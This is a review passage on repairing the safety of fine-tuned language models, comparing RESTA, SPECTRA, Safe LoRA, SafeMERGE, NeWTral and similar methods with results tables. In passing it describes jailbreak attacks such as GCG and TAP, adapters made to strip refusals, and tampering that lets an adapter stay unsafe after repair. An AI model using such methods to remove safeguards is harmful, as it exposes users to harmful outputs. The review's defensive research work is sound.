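Bhardwaj and colleagues tested RESTA in 2024 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which they fine-tuned on five harmless datasets: general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, and problems in programming and mathematics. They used both LoRA and full fine-tuning. GPT-4 judged the answers to four lists of harmful questions. The researchers wrote one of these lists, CatQA, which has 550 questions in 11 categories. They also used part of it to construct the safety vector, so the other three lists are the fairer test.

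On those three lists, the average share of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% with LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% with full fine-tuning. The 5.1% depends partly on DARE, which here dropped a random 30% of the fine-tuning changes before the repair; without DARE, RESTA reached 6.2%. The published averages for full fine-tuning don't match the individual results, which average about 10.9% before repair and 2.0% after, but the improvement is similar either way.

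The table gives the results for RESTA without DARE. Each cell in the task column shows the scores of the aligned, fine-tuned and repaired models, and the last column shows the share of harmful answers on CatQA before and after repair. The aligned model's share was 2.2%.

| Fine-tuning data | Task score (%) | Retention | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, LoRA | 61.4 / 65.0 / 64.2 | 78% | 36.0 → 15.0 |
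| Hindi, LoRA | 35.6 / 41.5 / 40.6 | 86% | 21.2 → 6.2 |
| English, LoRA | 87.0 / 90.0 / 89.0 | 67% | 33.2 → 13.5 |
| Code, LoRA | 11.6 / 15.9 / 14.6 | 71% | 46.4 → 20.9 |
| Mathematics, LoRA | 22.7 / 26.4 / 26.4 | 100% | 31.1 → 10.5 |
| Chinese, full | 61.4 / 65.8 / 65.8 | 100% | 28.9 → 7.1 |
| Hindi, full | 35.6 / 43.2 / 43.0 | 97% | 8.0 → 1.3 |
| English, full | 87.0 / 90.0 / 90.0 | 100% | 34.0 → 9.4 |
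| Code, full | 11.6 / 18.3 / 17.7 | 91% | 27.0 → 3.9 |
| Mathematics, full | 22.7 / 31.4 / 31.8 | 105% | 12.9 → 1.8 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues report that adding the safety direction lowered task performance by 2.41% for LoRA and 0.47% for full fine-tuning, relative to the fine-tuned model's whole score. LoRA models lost about a fifth of what they had gained from fine-tuning. However, those gains were small, and the drop in the LoRA model's programming score amounts to two problems out of 164.

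Full fine-tuning did better on both measures, while the LoRA models still gave harmful answers six times as often as the aligned model. Under the derivation, γ = 0.5 was probably too small for the LoRA models. When Bhardwaj and colleagues varied γ for a model fine-tuned on the Chinese data, its task score stayed close to the original up to about γ = 1, where it was as safe as the aligned model. A provider could presumably have used a larger γ with little loss in task performance.

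Adding the vector also partly restored safety in other languages. For LoRA models, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.6% to 27.4% on a Vietnamese translation of CatQA and from 55.1% to 37.8% on a Chinese one. The aligned model itself was much less safe in these languages than in English, with harmful shares of 10.2% and 15.3%.

### RESTA on later models

RESTA has worked less well for other researchers. *EnchTable* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a new method on several newer models. Some of these may have been fine-tuned from a pretrained model rather than an aligned one. They would then never have learned an aligned model's refusals, which would make this test harder than the original one.

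| Fine-tuned model | Task score (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, code | 67.4 → 61.6 | 80.2 → 2.0 |
| Llama 3, mathematics | 59.7 → 44.3 | 47.1 → 4.2 |
| Llama 3, medical | 73.7 → 61.7 | 8.3 → 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5, code | 68.3 → 66.2 | 32.4 → 5.6 |
| Mistral, general and code | 40.6 → 40.6 | 64.8 → 64.5 |
| Llama 3, code with LoRA | 60.1 → 60.1 | 27.3 → 27.6 |

In the last two rows RESTA had almost no effect, as one would expect if the correction was far too small. The medical model's result is more worrying, because RESTA made a fairly safe model less safe and lowered its score on medical questions by 12 points.

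Too strong a correction could explain this, because real networks do not simply become more cautious as γ grows. When Wu and colleagues increased the strength of their own safety vector on the Llama 3 coding model, the share of harmful answers fell and then rose again, while coding scores declined throughout. In the toy example, too large a γ makes the model refuse too much, but in a real model it eventually damages the model's abilities in general, including its ability to refuse.

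Wu and colleagues tried to make the vector purer and control its length. They trained the less safe copy under a constraint that treats the network as a linear function of its weights. Earlier work had found that this keeps task vectors from interfering with one another. They then scaled the vector to a tenth of the length of the fine-tuning shift and shrank it further in layers where it overlapped with what the model had learned for its task. In the best version, harmful answers fell to 1.9%, 0.6% and 0.2% for the Llama 3 coding, mathematics and medical models. The mathematics and medical scores hardly changed, and the coding score fell by three points.

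Neither the purer vector nor scaling was enough alone. On the coding task, the purer vector without scaling left the rate of harmful answers at 80.6%, about where it had started. An ordinary vector with scaling lowered the rate to 63.7%, and using both the purer vector and scaling lowered it to 2.9%. The vector's strength seems to matter as much as its direction.

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LSSF* that RESTA reduces general ability because even a safety vector made from a less safe copy contains changes that suppress that ability. To filter these out, they run harmful requests and the aligned model's refusals through the aligned model, find the directions in which each layer's output varies most, and keep only the part of the safety vector that acts along those directions. If the columns of U are the chosen directions for a layer and v is its safety vector, the filtered vector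 is UUᵀv.

They compared the two vectors on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA fine-tuning to sort Yahoo Answers questions by topic. RESTA cut the model's accuracy from 63% to 25% and raised its refusal rate on AdvBench only from 4% to 33%. With the filtered vector, accuracy was 64% and the refusal rate was 100%. RESTA did much better on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where accuracy fell only from 68% to 63% and the refusal rate was 94% after the repair. The fine-tuning data seem to have included some harmful examples, which would explain why refusals were so rare before the repair.

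A second experiment by Zhou and colleagues is more direct evidence of impurity. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training against jailbreaks. The model became safer, but its score on a set of hard reasoning problems fell from 68.3% to 20.0%, and its score for following precise instructions fell from 81.7% to 35.0%. When they added only the filtered part of that weight change to the original model, it became just as safe and kept its original scores. Filtering removed nearly all the harm these tests could detect, but researchers disagree about whether any safety vector can be entirely free of other learning.

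### Writing a refusal direction into the weights

All of these vectors come from a less safe copy of the model, which someone has to train and keep private. Two methods from 2026 don't need that copy because they start from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. Pushing activations along a refusal direction normally requires intervening every time the model runs, whereas a change to the weights is permanent and needs no special software.

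Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, give a general way to convert an activation direction into a weight change. They find the direction for a trait by comparing answers that display it with answers that don't, then build a simple weight change that pushes a layer's typical output along that direction. People can add or subtract these changes like ordinary task vectors. In a setting that brought out sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, subtracting the change for it lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's sycophancy score from 92.1 to 14.6 out of 100 without harming its general knowledge. An ordinary task vector, which requires fine-tuning, lowered the score only to 32.3. Perin and colleagues did not try to repair lost refusals.

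*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety direction to a fine-tuned model's weights, using a method called SPECTRA. SPECTRA first looks for a refusal direction in the aligned model, using 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. This gives one candidate for each layer and token position. SPECTRA picks the candidate whose removal most reduces refusals of harmful requests, provided that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests and removing it hardly changes how the model treats them. The chosen direction is called r.

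The next step uses the fine-tuned model. In one of its layers, SPECTRA takes a matrix W that writes that layer's results into the model's running state, runs harmful requests through the model and finds the main directions in which W's output varies. A projection matrix Π keeps the part of an output that lies along those directions and discards the rest. The repaired matrix is

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

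where α sets the strength. This is a closed-form edit: once r and Π are known, the new weights follow from a single calculation, with no training.

The effect is easiest to see in the layer's output. If the output for some input used to be h, it becomes

h′ = h + α (rᵀΠh) r

The term in brackets is a number that measures how far the output already points toward refusal, counting only the part that Π keeps. The edit adds more of the refusal direction in proportion to this number. If r has length 1 and α is 0.5, a harmful request for which the number is 2 gets an extra push of 1 toward refusal, while a harmless one for which it is 0.1 gets a push of 0.05. SPECTRA can therefore amplify a refusal signal that fine-tuning has weakened, but it cannot restore one that is gone. Guo and colleagues found that refusal tokens still gain strength inside a fine-tuned model, which is encouraging because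 it suggests that some of the signal remains.

Fine-tuning shifts the refusal direction and often the layer where it is strongest, so Chhabra and colleagues had to decide which direction to use and which layer to change. They tested the options on a medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with GCG, an attack that uses the model's weights to find a string of characters that overcomes its refusals. GCG succeeded on 31% of requests before any repair. Using the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction lowered this only to 25%. Using the aligned model's direction lowered it to 20% in the layer the direction came from, and to 4% in the layer where the fine-tuned model's direction was strongest. The aligned model's direction worked better because amplifying it affected harmful requests much more than harmless ones.

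They then tested SPECTRA on public versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned for medicine, law and finance, and of Gemma-2-9B-It fine-tuned for medicine and finance. The attacks included direct requests and GCG, as well as GPTFuzz, which mutates known jailbreak prompts, and TAP, in which a second model refines prompts by trial and error. Each cell shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the repair. The last column covers harmful requests specific to the model's field.

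| Model | Direct | GCG | GPTFuzz | TAP | Own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical | 0 → 0 | 31 → 6 | 8.8 → 0 | 22 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama, law | 0 → 0 | 66 → 43 | 15 → 13 | 58 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama, finance | 0 → 0 | 62 → 47 | 7.8 → 7.8 | 28 → 0 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
| Gemma, medical | 1 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 68.6 → 7 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma, finance | 21 → 0 | 66 → 1 | 64.7 → 0 | 8 → 10 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

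The Gemma results are impressive, especially because the edit changed only one attention matrix in one layer. GCG also searched for new strings against the repaired models, which is a tougher test than replaying old attacks. The Llama models improved less. GCG still succeeded against the finance version on nearly half of the requests, and GPTFuzz worked as well as before.

Four of the five models refused all or nearly all direct requests before the repair, so there was little ordinary refusal to restore. The experiments mostly measure resistance to jailbreaks, and they compare the repaired models only with the fine-tuned ones. Aligned models are vulnerable to jailbreaks too, so some repaired models may be safer than their aligned versions and others less safe. Chhabra and colleagues also tuned the strength and size of the projection separately for each model, which might not be feasible for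 a provider with thousands of personal adapters.

The models kept their specialist skills. Scores on two medical tests were unchanged for both medical models. On legal and financial tests, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 3.3. General ability also held up, except in the Gemma finance model, which lost 5 points on yes-or-no reading questions and 3.5 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Tests of longer conversations were inconclusive. The Gemma finance model's score for retaining a user's instructions fell from 29% to 13%, while the Gemma medical model's rose from 10% to 24%.

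Refusals of harmless requests barely increased. On 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, the share a model refused changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points. Average increases for five rival methods ranged from 7.5 to 94 points, though a method that makes a model refuse nearly everything has probably been run at the wrong strength. Alpaca's instructions rarely sound dangerous, so this is an easier test than one designed to detect over-refusal.

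Chhabra and colleagues attribute this restraint to the projection, which they describe as low-rank, meaning that it keeps only a few of the possible directions. But in their experiments it kept at least about half of them, and three quarters for the Llama law model. A projection that keeps so many directions probably blocks little, and much of the selectivity may come from the refusal direction itself, along which harmful and harmless requests already differ.

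They also traced where the refusal signal had been lost in the medical Llama model. The layer they edited wrote about a quarter less of the signal than the same layer in the aligned model. Almost all of this shortfall came from the layer's inputs, which earlier layers had changed, rather than from its own weights. SPECTRA therefore boosts the weakened signal at a later layer and leaves the original damage in place. This differs somewhat from RESTA's derivation, in which adding the safety vector cancels the harmful part of the fine-tuning shift.

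## The case for repairing only the parts that carry safety

SPECTRA restored most of Gemma's resistance to attack by changing one matrix in one layer. People who favor selective repair expect this to be typical, because they think most of the fine-tuning shift is harmless and a small part of it does nearly all the damage. On this view, interpolation loses useful learning throughout the model to fix a problem in a few places, and adding a safety vector changes weights that didn't need repair. They would rather find the damaging part and leave the rest of the user's model unchanged.

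The simplest selective repairs are a variation on interpolation:

θ_A + m ⊙ Δ

Here m contains a separate number between 0 and 1 for every weight, and ⊙ means elementwise multiplication. Interpolation sets every number in m to the same λ. Selective repair leaves most of them at 1 and lowers the others, and the difficulty is knowing which to lower. Some methods also add a safer update to the weights whose numbers they lowered.

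### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, make this choice one weight matrix at a time. They start with the difference between the aligned and pretrained versions of the matrix:

V = W_aligned − W_pretrained

They assume that safety depends on the directions in which V acts, so an update that stays within those directions should be harmless and one that strays outside them is suspect. To check an adapter's update ΔW, they compute

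C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖_F

where ‖V‖_F is the overall size of V, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying the update by C is meant to keep the part that lies in V's directions. They then measure the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, CΔW replaces ΔW. Otherwise the update stays as it was.

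The calculation needs no examples or training. It does need the pretrained weights, but a deliberately corrupted copy of the aligned model worked almost as well in their place. Since C only has to multiply the adapter's B matrix, the result is still an adapter of the same rank.

Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models to summarize conversations, with and without 100 harmful examples in the data. They put adapters on two attention matrices in each layer. Safe LoRA changed 7 of the 64 adapted matrices in Llama-2-7B-Chat, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed changes to about 35%. Each cell gives results for the aligned, fine-tuned and repaired models. The task score measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

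| Model and data | Task score (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, harmless | 34.0 / 49.6 / 51.0 | 3.0 / 9.7 / 3.9 |
| Llama-2, some harmful | 34.0 / 50.7 / 49.8 | 3.0 / 45.5 / 8.8 |
| Llama-3, harmless | 28.7 / 49.0 / 47.6 | 6.4 / 7.3 / 7.0 |
| Llama-3, some harmful | 28.7 / 49.4 / 49.0 | 6.4 / 20.6 / 10.3 |

The repaired models kept at least 93% of their gains from fine-tuning in every row of the table. But Llama-3 had lost hardly any safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, so there the repair removed 7% of its gain for very little improvement in safety.

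Safe LoRA's most dramatic result was on Llama-2 fine-tuned on Alpaca, where it cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 86.7% to 6.7%. The 86.7% overstates the danger, because Hsu and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, and GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the same answers at only 2.25 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning had also made the model worse at answering general questions, so there was no performance gain for the repair to preserve.

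The similarity test can detect an update that goes off to the side of V, but it cannot distinguish an update that goes forward along V from one that goes backward. If ΔW changes sign, so does CΔW, and the similarity between them stays the same. An update that exactly reversed alignment training would therefore get the same score as one that repeated it.

The correction may also be cruder than a projection, which is what Hsu and colleagues call it. C rescales each direction of the update according to how strongly V acts in it. A true projection would keep everything inside a set of directions and remove everything outside, but V is a large matrix that probably acts at least slightly in every direction, so projecting would remove nothing. For a square matrix, C's average scaling factor is the typical size of an entry in V. If alignment training changed a typical weight by 0.001, the average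 factor would be 0.001, and only V's strongest directions would keep much of the update, which comes close to resetting the matrix to its aligned weights.

One Safe LoRA experiment fits this reading. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its ASR from 3.03% to 95.76%. Correcting every adapted matrix returned the ASR to 3.03% and the score for general answers to 6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.31 for the aligned model. Deleting the adapter would have had much the same effect. Safe LoRA may therefore amount to interpolation with λ near 0 in the matrices it flags and λ = 1 everywhere else. If so, its success with summaries comes from choosing a few matrices whose updates the task didn't need.

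### SafeMERGE

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) flags matrices with the same test as Safe LoRA. It then mixes the user's update to those matrices with an update from a second adapter trained to be safe, rather than shrinking the user's update.

They train this safe adapter on harmful requests paired with safe answers from a public collection. They tried 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples and kept the version that gave the fewest harmful answers. A provider has to do this only once for each aligned model, because the same safe adapter can repair any user's adapter. The next step is to compute the similarity for each matrix in the user's adapter and flag those below the threshold, which worked best at about 0.7 for Llama-2 and 0.65 for Qwen-2. In a flagged matrix, the new update is

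ΔW_new = βΔW_user + (1 − β)ΔW_safe

and all other matrices keep the user's update. The best values of β were usually between 0.6 and 0.9. At β = 0.7, a flagged matrix gets interpolation with λ = 0.7 plus a safety vector with strength 0.3, so SafeMERGE combines the two earlier repairs and confines them to part of the model.

SafeMERGE changed a fairly large share of the adapted matrices, 28 of 64 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 34 of 56 in Qwen-2-7B-Instruct. But changing as few as eight made the models noticeably safer.

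Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned these models on school mathematics and on questions about biomedical research. They compared SafeMERGE with two repairs that change the whole adapter or model: RESTA and a merge with the aligned model like the one Farn and colleagues tested. The harm rows show the share of unsafe answers to DirectHarm, a list of harmful requests. All figures are percentages.

| Model and task | Measure | Aligned | Fine-tuned | RESTA | Whole-model merge | SafeMERGE |
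|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, mathematics | Task | 22.7 | 27.4 | 24.9 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| | Harm | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama-2, biomedical | Task | 55.2 | 72.6 | 57.1 | 64.5 | 72.2 |
| | Harm | 5.0 | 12.5 | 5.8 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen-2, mathematics | Task | 58.4 | 70.1 | 60.7 | 69.3 | 72.9 |
| | Harm | 18.2 | 25.3 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2, biomedical | Task | 73.6 | 79.6 | 75.8 | 78.5 | 80.3 |
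| | Harm | 18.2 | 26.0 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 8.5 |

On Llama-2, SafeMERGE's advantage was in task performance. It kept 98% of the gain on biomedical questions, against 53% for the whole-model merge and 11% for RESTA, while the three repaired models were about equally safe. On Qwen-2, it was also much safer than the others, and safer than the aligned model itself. Merging with the aligned model could hardly have achieved that, since the aligned Qwen-2 gave unsafe answers to 18.2% of requests. The improvement must come largely from the extra safety training in the safe adapter.

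The comparison therefore tests both the careful choice of matrices and the use of a better source of safety. A fairer comparison would mix the same safe adapter into every matrix. Djuhera and colleagues did something close to this when they raised the threshold until SafeMERGE changed every matrix. As more matrices changed, the models generally became safer but did worse at their tasks. Being selective therefore gives up some safety, though the better task performance may well be worth it.

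Choosing matrices by how far fine-tuning had moved them tests the idea that distance from the aligned model causes the damage. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this method lowered the mathematics score from 78.2% to 42.1% and still left 17.4% of answers unsafe. With the similarity test, the same model scored 78.5% and gave 8.8% unsafe answers. This suggests that direction is a better guide than distance, but the 42.1% is odd because the aligned model had scored 73.8% before any fine-tuning. The repair must have damaged an ability that both the aligned and fine-tuned models had, perhaps because it changed too many matrices or the wrong combination.

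### Finding the layers that control refusal

Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE infer a matrix's importance from its weights. In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measure how each layer affects the model's behavior. They scale one layer's weights in the aligned model up or down by 10% or 20% and count how often the model refuses harmless requests (over-refusal). In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, strengthening some layers increased these refusals, strengthening others reduced them, and many layers made little difference. This supports selective repair more directly, although the layers that control over-refusal may not be exactly the ones that control refusal of harmful requests.

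Zhang and colleagues pick the layer at each extreme and train a small repair adapter on just those two, using 100 harmful requests with safe answers. They switch the adapter on only when a request's activations are more like those of known harmful requests than those of harmless ones. They tested the repair on Llama-3.1 after fine-tuning it to label the sentiment of movie reviews, with harmful examples making up between 0 and 20% of the training data. The repair cut unsafe answers from an average of 11.5% to 0.1%, while accuracy on the task fell only from 92.4% to 92.3%.

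The switch would have sent nearly all the reviews to the unrepaired model, so the accuracy is weak evidence of how cleanly the adapter separates safety from the task. Any harmful request the switch fails to detect goes to the unrepaired model too. The method also needs a new training run for every fine-tuned model, unlike the other layer-based repairs.

### Restoring individual weights

A layer contains many millions of weights, and presumably most of them have little to do with refusal. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025), Yang, Tao and colleagues return individual weights to their aligned values a few at a time.

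They run 256 harmful requests through the aligned model and record its activations at the end of each request, two thirds of the way through the layers. The average of these activations is what they call the harmful direction. They do the same with the fine-tuned model, then look for the weights that would do most to bring its harmful direction back into line with the aligned model's. This requires a gradient g for each weight, which measures how a small increase in the weight would affect the mismatch between the two directions. A weight is eligible for restoration if

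g · (w_F − w_A) > 0

where w_F is its fine-tuned value and w_A its aligned value. Suppose fine-tuning has changed a weight from 0.50 to 0.53. If g is positive, lowering the weight reduces the mismatch, so the aligned value lies in the right direction and the weight is eligible. If g is negative, the weight would need to rise still further from 0.50, so it stays at 0.53.

The method takes the 0.2% of eligible weights with the largest gradients and sets them to their aligned values. It then recalculates everything and repeats, for up to 20 rounds. Yang and colleagues don't report the total share of weights restored, but it cannot exceed 4% of the weights in the layers covered, and the method leaves the last third of the model unchanged. Choosing weights by gradient is an approximation, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and restoration moves each weight all the way back.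 This is one reason to proceed in small rounds.

After five rounds, the method checks how well the model does its task. If the score has fallen by less than 5%, it runs up to 15 more rounds. Otherwise it starts again with a rollback in every round. The rollback uses 256 harmless examples from the user's training data to find which restored weights matter most to the task, and resets 20% of them to their fine-tuned values. In either case, if the task score falls by more than 5%, the method stops and returns the model from the previous round. A provider without the user's data cannot check the score or do the rollback, so it has to run all 20 rounds without knowing whether the model still does its task well.

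Yang and colleagues repaired 125 models, made by fine-tuning five aligned models on five tasks with five different amounts of harmful data. The average share of harmful answers fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, and task scores fell by an average of 2.93%. Only nine models needed the rollback. On one task, summarizing conversations, retention calculated from the published scores ranged from 90% to 102% for models trained on harmless data.

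The safety average depends heavily on the 100 models whose training data included harmful examples. The 25 trained only on harmless data gave harmful answers to an average of 4.7% of requests before any repair, compared with 3.7% for the aligned models. The experiment therefore shows that restoring a few weights can undo deliberate or accidental poisoning, which is the harder problem, but it provides weaker evidence about ordinary personalization because the models trained on harmless data had lost so little safety.

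Some repaired models became safer than their aligned versions. Aligned Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 35.5% of the requests on one list, but to only 1.8% after harmful fine-tuning and repair. Yang and colleagues explain that the repair made the model's activations on harmless requests look more like the aligned model's activations on harmful ones, so it rejected some harmful requests that the aligned model had mistaken for harmless. The same change could easily make a model refuse harmless requests. Yang and colleagues measured harmful answers and task scores, which might not reveal such refusals.

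The method takes about 47 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on a fast graphics processor. It also loses the compact form of a LoRA adapter, which stores its update as two thin matrices. Two such matrices generally can't represent the update after scattered entries are reset to zero, so a provider would have to store either a full repaired model for each user or a long list of restored weights alongside each adapter.

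Several other methods work at a similar scale. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2024) introduces IRR, which identifies and removes unsafe parts of the fine-tuning shift. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) cites two more methods from 2025. NLSR realigns a model neuron by neuron, and Safe Delta aims to preserve safety consistently across varied fine-tuning data.

### Learning the repair from examples

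All these methods use hand-written rules. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) instead train a neural network to turn an unsafe adapter into a safer one, a method they call NeWTral. They doubt that any fixed correction can suit every adapter, because they found that the weight changes that make adapters from different fields safe point in almost unrelated directions.

NeWTral learns from pairs of adapters. One adapter in each pair was trained only on data from a professional field, such as medicine or law, and the other was trained on the same data mixed with safety examples. Nearly all of the eight fields had ten datasets each, and two adapters per field were held back for testing. NeWTral handles an adapter's A and B matrices separately, treating each as a long list of numbers and learning to predict the corresponding list in the adapter trained with safety examples.

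NeWTral contains two such translators, because neither was good enough alone. The cautious one moves an adapter about a quarter of the distance to its safe counterpart, and the aggressive one moves it further than the whole distance. A third, smaller network, the router, looks at simple statistics for each matrix, such as the average and spread of its numbers, and decides how to blend the two results:

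W_repaired = (1 − g) · W_cautious + g · W_aggressive

The router set g, a value from 0 to 1, for each matrix without access to the safe adapter, yet its values correlated at 0.85 with how much correction each matrix needed.

Arazzi and colleagues tested NeWTral on seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives averages over all seven, with Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, as the judge. The last column shows the change in correct answers to harmless questions in the adapter's field.

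| Repair | ASR (%) | Change in correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 0 |
| Cautious translator | 27.9 | −0.5 |
| Aggressive translator | 11.4 | −23.0 |
| Both, blended by the router | 12.2 | −3.7 |
| Retraining with safety data | 3.1 | −2.8 |

The blend was nearly as safe as the aggressive translator and kept far more knowledge. It lowered ASR from about 70% to 13%, averaged over three judges. Arazzi and colleagues also report that it scored 88% on "knowledge fidelity", which measures how closely the repaired model's answers resemble those of the unrepaired one. High fidelity doesn't necessarily mean that the model retained what it learned from fine-tuning, since the two models can also give similar answers to questions that fine-tuning didn't teach them to answer. When Arazzi and colleagues left a whole field out of the training pairs and tested NeWTral on adapters from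 that field, ASR was 0.7 to 6.7 points higher.

Unlike the other experiments in this section, these ran the adapters on pretrained models, which had no refusal behavior to begin with. Arazzi and colleagues chose these models so that any refusals must have come from the repaired adapter. This makes NeWTral's success more impressive in one way, because its network added safety that the models never had. But the experiments don't show how well the method would repair a personalized version of an aligned model. That would require a translator trained on adapters for that model.

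The researchers also tried NeWTral on 14 adapters that other people had published on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Twelve became safer. Over all 14, the share of misuse requests that got a coherent, harmful answer fell from 49.2% to 34.9%, a much smaller improvement than in the main experiments. For an adapter built to give risky financial advice, the share fell from 63% to 16%. For the two adapters that became less safe, it rose by 4 and 6 percentage points, and NeWTral left many of their matrices untranslated. Across individual requests, 207 answers changed from harmful to safe, but 61 changed from safe to harmful.

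Five of the 14 adapters were designed to remove refusals from aligned models, but Arazzi and colleagues tested them on pretrained models, which had no refusals to remove. The other nine were tested on the models they were made for, so their results better show how well NeWTral works on adapters made by other people. Arazzi and colleagues also found that a malicious publisher with access to NeWTral could design an adapter that stays unsafe after translation. After translation, the tampered adapter answered 85.0% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% for the untampered version.

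### What each repair requires

More precise repairs usually need more information. Safe LoRA needs the pretrained weights as well as the aligned ones, and SafeMERGE also needs a collection of safety examples. A provider with thousands of users also has to consider how often the work must be done. SafeMERGE and RESTA need only one training run per aligned model, while SLDR needs one for each user. Stepwise restoration needs up to 20 rounds of gradient calculations. With NeWTral, whoever trains the translator does almost all the work, and the person with the unsafe adapter needs no data.

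The table lists what is necessary to make each repair, leaving aside the tests used to choose its strength or threshold.

| Method | Aligned weights | Pretrained weights | Safety examples | Task examples | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| RESTA | Yes | No | Harmful examples, to make the less safe copy | No | Once per aligned model |
| SPECTRA | Yes | No | 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests | No | No |
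| Safe LoRA | Yes | Yes, or a less safe copy | No | No | No |
| SafeMERGE | Yes | Yes, or a less safe copy | 100 to 2,500, with safe answers | No | Once per aligned model |
| SLDR | Yes | No | 100 with safe answers, plus reference requests | No | Once per fine-tuned model |
| Stepwise restoration | Yes | No | 256 harmful requests | Only for the rollback and task checks | No, but up to 20 rounds of gradients |
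| NeWTral | No | Yes, as the model the adapters run on | Only to train the translator | Only to train the translator | Once per underlying model |

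## The objection that safety cannot be separated from other learning

Sceptics accept that editing a model's weights can restore its refusals, but they doubt that an edit can do this without affecting anything else. A targeted repair needs directions in the weights that affect safety and little else. The sceptics argue that the directions researchers have found so far affect everything a model learns. Correcting a model along those directions would then remove some of what the user taught it, in proportion to the safety gained.

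The first premise is close to a definition of targeted repair, so the dispute is mostly about the second. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) gives a reason to expect that the second is true. A model can't refuse a request for malware unless it recognizes what the request is for, and it needs the same understanding of code to help an honest programmer.

### Keeping only the top alignment directions

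The main evidence comes from Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They studied five aligned models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the pretrained version from the aligned one and applied a singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the change each accounts for. If the columns of U_k are the top k directions, the projection P_k = U_kU_kᵀ splits any later fine-tuning shift in two:

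Δ = P_kΔ + (I − P_k)Δ

The first term is the part of the shift that lies along the top alignment directions, and the second is everything else.

Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each aligned model twice, once on 20,000 mathematics problems and once on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each weight change that lay along the top alignment directions. They tested the mathematics models on school problems and the harmful models on AdvBench requests, with GPT-4o-mini rating the harm from 1 to 5. If the top alignment directions were specific to safety, keeping them should preserve much of the effect of the harmful training and little of the effect of the mathematics training. As a control, they kept the same number of random directions instead.

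The table gives the results for half of the directions. Each cell shows the results for the aligned model, the fine-tuned model, the version with the top half and the version with a random half.

| Model | Mathematics score (%) | Harm score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47 / 61 / 55 / 53 | 1.55 / 2.09 / 1.92 / 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61 / 72 / 65 / 64 | 1.47 / 2.16 / 1.81 / 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 / 81 / 76 / 75 | 1.30 / 2.12 / 1.66 / 1.48 |
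| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 / 36 / 25 / 22 | 2.80 / 4.07 / 3.51 / 3.34 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 / 30 / 26 / 25 | 1.74 / 3.41 / 2.61 / 2.15 |

The top directions preserved more of both effects than random ones, even though they contained no larger share of either shift. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that a change along these directions strongly affects any behavior, good or bad.

They say the directions amplify both kinds of behavior equally, but their figures suggest otherwise. On average, the top half preserved 47% of the gain in mathematics, against 35% for a random half. For the increase in harm, the averages were 54% and 30%. The gap was therefore about twice as large for harm as for mathematics. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the top alignment directions seem somewhat more related to safety than to mathematics.

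The procedure also seems to lose part of the update. Keeping a random 99% of the directions should preserve nearly all of each effect, but on average it preserved only about two thirds. Rounding errors might explain this, since fine-tuning changes the weights very little. Whatever the cause, differences of a point or two in the table mean little.

The results are still a problem for Safe LoRA, because it treats an update as harmless if it stays within the alignment directions. Harmful updates confined to those directions did more harm than ones confined to random directions.

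Alignment training teaches much more than refusal, so Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the test with a narrower update. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama models on safe answers alone and used the directions of the resulting weight change. The pattern was broadly the same, but the training had not made the models very safe. Llama 2's harm score fell only from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the official aligned version.

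### Mixed data and overlapping directions

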